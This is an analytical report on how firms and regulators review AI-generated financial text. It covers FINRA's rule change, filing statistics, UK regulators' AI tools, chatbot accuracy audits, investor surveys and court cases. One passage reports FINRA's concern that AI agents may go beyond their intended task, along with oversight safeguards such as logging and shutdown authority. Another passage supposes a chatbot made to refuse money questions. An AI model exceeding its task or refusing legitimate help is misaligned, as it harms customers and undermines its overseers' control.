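Sorting text into risk categories is harder for a chatbot than for a brochure. A firm knows that a brochure about past returns contains performance data, but a program has to classify each chatbot reply, and it will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 replies recommend a product, and the program recognises 90% of those recommendations. It will place the other 1,000 in the low-risk group. If 8% of recommendations are misleading, about 80 misleading ones will receive the lightest review. A firm that samples the low-risk group should therefore record sorting errors as well as misleading text.

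Arroyave, a consultant who spent several years running compliance technology at a broker, points out that a firm must capture a message before anyone can review it. Brokers rely on outside suppliers to build the software that captures messages from each new platform. If a platform changes its interface and the software stops working, the firm is liable for the gap in its records.

Gaps in the archive can also bias a sample. The sample still gives a fair estimate of the rate of misleading replies if the software loses a random 5% of chatbot conversations. But if the software loses every conversation from a new mobile app, the sample will include none of them, and the estimate will be too low if the chatbot misleads more often in the app. Comparing the number of conversations in the archive with the number the chatbot's own server recorded would reveal either loss.

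Arroyave wants FINRA to protect firms from liability if they vetted, tested and monitored their suppliers in good faith. This would be fairer to a careful firm whose supplier fails without warning. But it would not protect customers any better, and firms might have less reason to look for gaps once they had completed the required vetting.

The letter also asks FINRA to say how firms should govern an AI system that reviews text rather than writes it. Arroyave recommends recording which version of the model reviewed each message, and monitoring the model for false alarms, misses and changes in behaviour. Otherwise, a firm could formally comply with the rule while its automated reviewer failed without anyone noticing. A firm that sends people only the flagged messages cannot monitor for misses, because nobody checks the messages that the model didn't flag.

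Arroyave proposes sending slang, idioms and context-dependent language to human reviewers by default, arguing that current AI cannot judge them reliably. The letter gives no test results, and its examples, such as "we killed that trade", are not very persuasive, because a current language model that sees the whole message can probably work out what the phrase means. Human review is easier to justify when the reviewer can look up the customer's file or ask a question.

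In *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta (2026) argues that firms should supervise the model that produces messages instead of the individual messages. Gupta, who works on financial models and wrote in a personal capacity, calls reviewing any one message "theater" when a model drafts ten thousand. Gupta would borrow from model risk management, the practices that financial institutions already use to control models whose errors could be costly. Federal guidance called SR 26-2 sets out these practices.

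The letter recommends four controls. Before launch, the firm would test the model for faults that Rule 2210 forbids, including misleading performance claims and omitted risks. After launch, it would monitor live output for the same faults and set thresholds at which a person must step in. People would read the high-risk messages, and the firm would sample the rest. A team independent of the business using the model would assess it and document its known weaknesses, so that an examiner could inspect the whole system of controls.

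This approach suits errors that a chatbot repeats. If the instructions sent with every question contain the wrong fee, a test before launch should find the error, and correcting it once fixes every later reply. The approach is less suited to rare errors, or to the savings answer, which is sound for most customers who receive it. Even a well-tested model will give some people misleading replies, which the firm can find and correct only by checking individual messages.

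"Theater" is also too strong a word for reading a random sample of messages, since that is how the firm would learn whether the model still behaves as it did in testing. Gupta accepts sampling for lower-risk output, so the disagreement with the current rule is about approving messages one by one. Someone would also have to decide which omitted risks matter in the proposed tests.

The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) supports the change and comments only on the factor about the preparer's qualifications. It issues credentials and discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gave them weight. Credentials may be useful evidence about a person who writes a brochure, but for a chatbot they are evidence about the supervisor, who could be well qualified and still oversee a model that often omits risks.

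State regulators had urged caution a year earlier, while FINRA was collecting ideas for a wider review of its rules. In a letter, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA, 2025) said that any modernisation should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. Ending advance approval for whole categories of communication is arguably not narrow, although a firm could limit the effect by keeping advance approval for any communication that recommends a product or quotes performance.

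FINRA asked commenters to support their arguments with data where possible, but Mannello, Collins, Arroyave and Gupta report no error rates for advance approval, sampling or automated review. Readers therefore cannot tell from their letters which method catches misleading text most often.

The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA would need the SEC's approval to adopt the change and does not appear to have requested it by early December. NASAA's *Comment Letters*, a list that runs to 4 December, includes letters to the SEC about several other FINRA proposals but none about this one. The separate change on performance projections went to the SEC in February, and Almazora reported its approval in October, so approval of a filing made in early 2027 might take most of that year. Principals must still approve retail communications in advance unless an existing exemption applies.

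### What the filing data show

From January 2023 to December 2025, FINRA's advertising staff reviewed 177,399 retail communications that brokers were required to file.

| Communications | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| – from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| – with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

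Communications filed before use were noncompliant more than twice as often as those filed afterwards because of filings by new firms, which made up 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant communications filed before use. Of the 3,206 that established firms filed before use, about 190 (6%) were noncompliant, a lower rate than for communications filed after use. Among new firms' filings, the rate was 69%. Two likely reasons are that new firms are inexperienced and that they must file everything they distribute widely, whereas established firms file mainly material about particular products.

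FINRA also proposes to let firms file certain fund rankings and comparisons within ten business days after using them, instead of beforehand as they must now. It argues that the risk is low because only 13% of these communications were noncompliant, compared with 24% of everything filed before use. But the 24% is high mainly because of new firms. A better comparison is with the 150,295 investment-company communications that firms already file after use. About 10% of those were noncompliant, so rankings and comparisons are slightly riskier by that standard.

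FINRA recognises that investors could act on misleading information before anyone corrected it. A firm could file a ranking up to ten business days after it began using it, and in 2025 FINRA took another 15 business days on average to review communications filed after use. A misleading ranking could therefore remain in use for about five weeks before FINRA replied.

FINRA proposes to extend its scrutiny of new firms by starting their year of required advance filing at their first filing instead of when they become members. On average, new firms made their first filing 111 business days after joining, more than five months into the year. The change would not affect firms that never file. Of the 339 firms that joined during the three years, 186 filed nothing under the requirement, and the published data do not show which of them had nothing to file and which should have filed but did not.

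The data also provide a limited test of advance approval, which FINRA wants to make optional. A principal had to approve each communication before the firm filed it, yet FINRA's staff found fault with about one in ten of those filed after use. Advance approval evidently lets many violations through, though some are technical.

The figures cannot show what share of faults principals catch, because nobody counted the drafts they rejected or corrected. If principals stopped 30 noncompliant drafts for every 10 they approved, they missed 25% of the noncompliant drafts, but if they stopped only 5, they missed 67%. A firm that keeps its rejected drafts could make this calculation for its own principals before deciding whether to stop requiring their approval.

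The overall rates do not describe brokers' communications in general, because the filings are not a random sample. They cover only certain kinds of text and leave out most one-to-one chatbot replies, which count as correspondence. They also come from 593 firms, with an average of 299 filings per firm but a median of eight, so a small number of firms supplied most of the data.

Filings can also be noncompliant for purely technical faults. Staff commonly object to false or misleading language, inadequate disclosure of risk and the way a firm presents investment performance, but FINRA doesn't give separate counts for any of these or for the technical faults. It also doesn't break the results down by whether AI wrote the text, so readers can't tell from a yearly change in the rate whether AI has made communications better or worse.

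FINRA published no measure of what its reviewers missed. If they recognised 80% of the noncompliant communications filed after use and flagged no compliant ones, the true noncompliance rate would be 12.5% instead of 10%, and they would have passed about 4,300 noncompliant communications. These would be 2.8% of all the communications they passed. A second team that read a random 1,000 of the passed communications, without seeing the first team's notes, would therefore expect to find about 28 noncompliant ones. FINRA has the capacity for such a test, since its staff review almost 60,000 filings a year.

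The test would be especially useful because reviews have become much faster. The average review of a communication filed after use took 38 business days in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. For communications filed before use, the average fell from 40 days to 17. FINRA doesn't explain why, though it says it is exploring AI and other technologies to make its reviews more efficient and effective. Shorter queues could account for all of the change, even if staff still spend as long on each filing. FINRA combined the three years' noncompliance rates, so the published data don't show whether staff found fewer faults as reviews got faster.

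### How UK regulators use AI to look for misleading practices

FINRA's staff review material that firms send them, while UK regulators have begun using AI to examine what firms show the public. DRCF (2026) describes several of the UK tools. Its publisher, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, brings together the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom.

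The CMA, which enforces consumer law, has built an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would and records what it sees. One of its targets is drip pricing, in which a business advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges during checkout. For example, an advertised price of £100 might become £118 on the final page. The first page leaves out a material cost, much as an unbalanced claim does, and a reviewer who saw only that page could not detect the omission. The agent can because it continues to the final page.

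This work recently helped the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others. The agent is therefore useful for enforcement, but its accuracy can't be judged from these numbers. Opening an investigation does not establish that a business broke the law, and the DRCF does not report how many businesses the agent examined or how many of its alerts were wrong. The CMA's actions would cover 27% of the businesses examined if there were 400, but only 0.3% if there were 40,000.

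The DRCF also reports no estimate of what the agent missed. The CMA could estimate this by having staff go through the checkout on a random sample of the websites the agent cleared. The sample should include sites where the price depends on the customer's choices, since an agent that declines every optional extra may never encounter a charge that most customers pay.

The FCA ran a short pilot on "sludge", which is design that puts obstacles in consumers' way, such as making a subscription hard to cancel. Auditors traditionally look for sludge by clicking through a website themselves. In the pilot, language models simulated different consumers and completed many audits quickly. But the models read web pages imperfectly, their instructions had to be written carefully to get consistent results, and people still had to check the findings. The DRCF doesn't quantify any of these problems or give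 a miss rate.

Simulated customers could help reviewers check claims that depend on context. A reviewer reading the savings answer usually doesn't know when the customer will need the money, but a tester who invents the customer does. Suppose a broker creates 200 simulated customers who all need their savings in three months, and has half of them mention it. If the chatbot recommends the investment fund to 5 of the 100 who mention the deadline and 90 of the 100 who don't, the firm learns that the chatbot usually accounts for a deadline it is told about but rarely asks about one. Real conversations can't show this clearly because the firm can't see the deadlines that customers don't mention.

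A test with simulated customers would be most useful for comparing versions of the chatbot, for example before and after the firm instructs it to ask about deadlines. It would not show how many real customers received unsuitable advice, or which ones. To estimate the number, the firm would need to know how many of its customers have short deadlines and whether they phrase their questions as the simulated customers do.

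The four regulators also described how they evaluate their own AI tools. Evaluators typically define the task, give the tool test questions with the relevant documents, and compare its output with reference answers. They judge accuracy, style and overall substance against criteria set in advance, and the tool passes if it reaches a threshold. The regulators value these tests because they can repeat them consistently for different models. They also found that writing the questions and reference answers takes a long time, and that the method works best when the technical requirements are easy to state.

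That last condition suits the bond fund's fee much better than the question of whether an answer about its returns is balanced. An overall pass mark can also hide a complete failure on one kind of misleading claim, so a firm should set a separate pass mark for each kind, with enough questions on each to give a reliable result.

After the regulators improve a prompt on one set of documents, they test it on another to see whether it still works. A broker that adjusts an LLM judge's instructions until it labels 200 old conversations correctly should likewise test the judge on other conversations, because it will probably be less accurate on new ones than on those 200.

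One regulator also built a system that searches approved documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The DRCF says this reduces errors but cannot eliminate them, so the regulators treat it as one safeguard among several. Similarly, a broker's chatbot that answers from the fund's prospectus makes fewer errors but can still make some, so it needs other safeguards too.

### Logs and human checks at firms

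Firms have published much less than regulators about how their reviews work, so FINRA's descriptions of their practices are the main public record. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms continuously monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This may include storing prompt and output logs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias.

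Version records help a firm correct an error after finding it. Suppose an update on 3 June makes the chatbot quote the 0.36% fee, and a reviewer notices on 17 June. With a record of the update, the firm can retrieve every reply about the fee from the new version and write to the customers who received the wrong figure. It can also check whether the old version made the same mistake. If the log contains only the text of the replies, the firm can still search for "0.36%", but it may not learn what caused the error or whether the update introduced others.

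FINRA offers these practices for firms to consider but doesn't say how many outputs people should check or how often. It reports no error rates from firms that already follow them and no estimate of how many misleading messages their checks missed. A firm could follow every suggestion and still not know what share of unbalanced answers its reviewers catch.

The chatbot's log may also miss some of the AI-generated text that reaches customers. FINRA found that firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, and that their early projects were mainly internal. An adviser might paste an internal tool's summary of the bond fund's prospectus into an email. If the summary leaves out the risk from rising interest rates, the email will too. The firm's email archive will list the adviser as the sender, and a review limited to chatbot conversations will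 miss the message. Linking the internal tool's log to the email archive would let the firm find such messages.

*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the oversight report for 2027, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The figure counts firms, including those that use AI only internally, so it does not measure how much AI-generated text customers receive. It also does not measure how well firms review that text.

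FINRA is particularly concerned about AI agents, which can carry out several steps with little or no human involvement. They may go beyond their intended task, and an early error can affect every later step. For example, an agent might misread a bond fund's fee, use the wrong figure to rank the fund above its rivals, and then email the ranking to 200 customers. A reviewer who sees only the ranking has to work back through the agent's steps to find the mistake.

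The suggested safeguards include giving agents narrow access to the firm's systems, logging their activity in detail, making clear who can shut them down, and keeping them out of trading, payments and account changes. Most of these limit the damage an agent can do but would not stop it from misleading a customer, for example by sending the wrong ranking. The activity log is more useful for review because it could show where the agent got the 0.36% figure, as long as it records the documents the agent read as well as the emails it sent.

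In reviews during 2025 and 2026, FINRA found uneven supervision of products involving private credit (loans from lenders other than banks), vague procedures and inconsistent disclosure of how funds value their holdings. Among other practices, its report highlights updating marketing material when the finances of the company behind an investment get worse.

Text can become misleading after a reviewer has correctly approved it. If a web page says that a bond fund has lost money in only one of the past ten years, and the fund then loses money again, the page will be wrong even though nobody has edited it. Neither approving text in advance nor reviewing a sample of new messages will catch this. A firm could keep a list of the facts on which each page and stock answer depends, and have a program send the text back to a reviewer whenever one of those facts changes.

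## Audits, surveys and cases of answers that reached the public

A chatbot can also give answers that are out of date. On 28 May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle received an answer from ChatGPT that named him as the current pope. A Dutch broadcaster got the same error from Microsoft's Copilot, in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. The journalists were taking part in an audit, in which experts put set questions to public chatbots and grade the answers. Auditors see only what any reader would see, so they can test a chatbot without its owner's permission or its logs.

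### How journalists graded news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran an audit with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers and at least one fault of any severity in 81%.

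| Kind of fault | Answers with a significant fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | A link to a page that does not contain the claim |
| Accuracy | 20% | Francis as the current pope |
| Missing context | 14% | One side of a radio debate about China's exports |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | A politician's praise of NATO, repeated as fact |
| Opinion added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% | The word "simplistic", which the broadcaster had not used |

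An answer can count in several rows, and the last row covers only answers that drew on the broadcaster's own material.

The 45% figure does not measure the prevalence of misleading text, because it counts a correct statement with a useless link as a fault, even though the reader is left with a true belief. Gemini also accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, while no other chatbot exceeded 24%. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would make. The accuracy figure is a better guide to false answers, and it ranged only from 18% to 22% across the four chatbots.

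Missing context is the nearest equivalent to an unbalanced claim. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A check that only looked for the numbers 25 and 219 in the source would have missed the error, because both appear there.

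Significant faults of context appeared in 23% of Copilot's answers, compared with about 10% for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. A broker that tells its chatbot to be brief may therefore get more answers that omit a risk. The audit has no figure for context-dependent claims, because the journalists judged whether an answer would serve a general, non-expert reader.

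The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant fault, against 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall rate of 45% is also less precise than 2,709 answers would suggest, because about 90 of them came from each question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would be equivalent to about 270 independent answers, and the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points instead of 2.

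Grades varied between broadcasters too. One found significant accuracy faults in 8% of the answers it graded and another in 40%. Each graded only about 120 core answers, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a wide range. Chatbots may do worse in some languages, and some journalists may grade more strictly. The EBU tried to make the grading consistent but accepts that differences in grading probably explain some of the variation.

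The BBC alone had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. Among the BBC's answers in the two rounds, the share with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37% in six months, and the share with significant faults of context fell from 22% to 13%. Accuracy faults fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three of the chatbots between the rounds, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

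The audit tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. Today's chatbots probably make fewer of these errors, but the audit cannot show how many fewer.

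### How chatbots answered money questions

Which?, a British consumer organisation, has run two tests with questions closer to those a broker's customers ask. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes the first, from September 2025. Six AI tools answered 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights, and experts, including Which?'s money and legal helpline staff, graded 228 answers. TechRound reported that overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

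Which? planted a mistake in one question, asking how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The limit for an Isa, a tax-free savings or investment account, was £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the £25,000, which could lead a customer to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. A grounding check that covered only the claims in the reply could easily pass the bad answers, because the false figure came from the question.

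Which? ran the second test in 2026, putting 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Researchers marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Gemini came first with 68% overall, and ChatGPT and Perplexity came last with 60%. The answers included all the main kinds of misleading claim.

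| Kind of fault | What the chatbots did | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False | ChatGPT named a savings product that does not exist | A list of current products |
| Out of date | Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that ended in October 2024 | The current rates |
| Unbalanced | Several answers with investment tips left out basic risks | A view of what an investor has to know |
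| Wrong for the reader | ChatGPT and Gemini gave a British customer insurance information that suited an American one | The customer's country |

An answer in the Which? test may lose two marks for a small error or fifteen for a fabricated claim, so Gemini's 67% for accuracy does not mean that 67% of its answers were correct. Which? did not publish a count of false or unbalanced answers, so its test shows that these faults occur but not how often.

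Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. That is a good reason not to apply the scores to money questions in general, but a single invented product shows that ChatGPT could invent one. OpenAI said that its own tests with web search switched on had produced different results, and that it was still improving its models, including GPT-5.5. Which? named the products it tested but not the underlying models, so it would be hard to tell from a later test whether a new model had fixed a particular fault.

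The chatbots did better on questions whose answers are easy to find online. All five explained equity release, which lets older homeowners take money out of their homes, and mentioned its potential risks. But several omitted the risks of investing when Which? asked for investment tips. Web pages about equity release may state the risks more consistently than pages of investment tips do, and a chatbot that summarises the web would repeat that imbalance.

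One question worked like mystery shopping, in which a tester poses as a customer. Testers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, and revealed a £35,000 salary and a £10,000 deposit only if the chatbot asked. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both, while Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only about salary. A financial regulator could test the savings answer the same way, with a shopper who mentions the three-month deadline only if asked.

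### Text that no financial firm has to review

A broker would be responsible if its own chatbot invented a savings product, but no financial firm is responsible when ChatGPT does. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, although tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The same statement that the bond fund charges 0.36% could therefore be subject to a firm's review procedures on one website and to none on another. Which? (2026) pointed out in a submission to the FCA that general consumer law and data protection law set minimum requirements for businesses that use AI. These requirements are much less specific than a duty to supervise financial communications.

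The submission was for the Mills Review, which the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to lead. He published seven recommendations on 6 July 2026, listed in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). The first is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between what the FCA regulates and what it does not. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the FCA should spend three to six months reviewing general-purpose models outside the perimeter, including how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. In *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Mills thinks the UK should consider whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulation.

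Another recommendation is a public-interest AI service that would help people with their finances by giving them a better source of answers. The FCA or an independent auditor could test it on the same questions as the commercial chatbots.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in a speech on 19 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu wanted financial answers from general-purpose chatbots to carry "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but the FCA set providers no deadline. The FCA also published examples of how firms use AI, including how they test results across different groups of customers, but these impose no new requirements.

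The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy from others, so a broker would be responsible for the answers of a chatbot built on OpenAI's model.

### What young investors believe

Readers are the last check on text that nobody else reviews, but many of them think someone else is checking it. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly thought regulation covers AI-generated financial information. Respondents were more likely to trust AI tools (56%) than the press (46%). International Adviser adds that 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, and 32% thought they could get compensation from one of two official schemes if the decision went badly.

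The confusion extends beyond young investors. EconoTimes reported that in a separate survey of 5,026 consumers for the FCA, only 40% correctly answered that someone who got advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool had no formal route for recourse.

Someone who thinks a regulator oversees an answer has less reason to check it. However, 73% of the young investors knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood that they needed to check its sources. The survey measured beliefs rather than how many errors people catch, and agreeing that sources need checking is easier than checking them. Even people who check a source may not find the problem. A person who followed ChatGPT's link about extreme weather could have found the missing context, but a page that praises the bond fund's three best years will only confirm what the customer was told.

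Fluent writing makes checking seem less necessary. In its submission, Which? cites research in which laypeople preferred legal advice from language models to advice from lawyers because the models wrote more briefly and simply. Which? also notes that laypeople have trouble detecting errors in this advice because it reads so well.

### Should the rules cover general-purpose chatbots?

The main argument for wider rules is that people already use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions and often assume they are protected. Another is competition between regulated firms and AI platforms outside the regulatory perimeter, a tension that TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes. A broker has to pay for reviewers, logs and tests, while a general-purpose chatbot can answer the same customer without them. If this makes the broker's chatbot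 more cautious, some customers will take their questions to the unsupervised one.

In October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Mills Review found the existing framework broadly fit for purpose and did not propose a special rulebook for AI. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the duties of regulated firms unchanged, but it is less persuasive for general-purpose chatbots, because those duties do not apply to them.

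A better objection is that wider rules could take away useful answers. One hope in the Mills Review is that AI will help people who go without financial advice. If OpenAI had to meet the standards for regulated advice whenever a user mentioned money, it might make ChatGPT refuse to answer. People who would never pay an adviser would then lose the good explanation of equity release along with the one-sided investment tips.

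Disclaimers would avoid that drawback, and a clear one could correct the belief that regulation covers the answer. They are less likely to help a reader spot the wrong fee. Most young investors already know that AI makes mistakes, and a general warning made no difference in the experiment with medical students.

A duty to measure errors would be a more useful compromise. Even the largest provider could learn a lot from a few thousand randomly sampled conversations about money. It could have experts grade them and publish separate rates for false figures, omitted risks and advice that ignored what the user had said. The EBU has asked AI developers to publish regular results for news answers by language and market. A duty to measure errors would give the FCA evidence to decide whether stricter rules were worthwhile, without requiring providers to approve answers in advance.

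### Faults that ended in court

Some court cases involve customers who acted on a wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduced fare after travelling if he applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

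In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded Moffatt, a customer, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. FINRA likewise does not accept that adding a link corrects a misleading message.

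The chatbot's answer was subtly false, wrong only about when a customer could apply. A keyword list would have missed the error, but a grounding check that compared the answer with the linked page should have caught it. Random sampling might have taken a long time, because if one conversation in 10,000 concerned bereavement fares, reviewers would have needed to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Testers could have found the error much sooner by writing a question for each condition in the airline's policies. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, but these checks would work the same way in either case.

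Moffatt discovered the error because the chatbot had promised him money that the airline then refused to pay. If it had wrongly told him that Air Canada had no bereavement fares, he would have paid the full price and might never have found out. Many financial errors are similarly hard for customers to notice. A customer who pays 0.63% instead of 0.36% sees only a slightly smaller balance, and one who bought the fund after hearing only about its best years may blame the market for a loss.

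Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim, found it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

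Riehl had a professional habit of checking and knew where to look, whereas a customer asking about a bond fund may have neither advantage. The ruling concerns defamation in one American state, so it does not settle how a British court would treat financial information. But it illustrates how the disclaimers the FCA requests may protect the provider more than the reader.

Complaints reach a firm more often than lawsuits do, but they too depend on someone noticing the error. Suppose a broker's chatbot sends 5,000 misleading replies, one customer in 50 notices, and a tenth of those complain. The firm receives ten complaints and cannot estimate the total from them. It can use each complaint to search its log, though, and a search for the same wrong fee might find hundreds of other customers who never complained. Rusu wants firms' reports of major incidents to include significant AI failures and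 near misses. The reports would then cover some errors that staff caught before a customer lost money, but still not those that nobody recognised.
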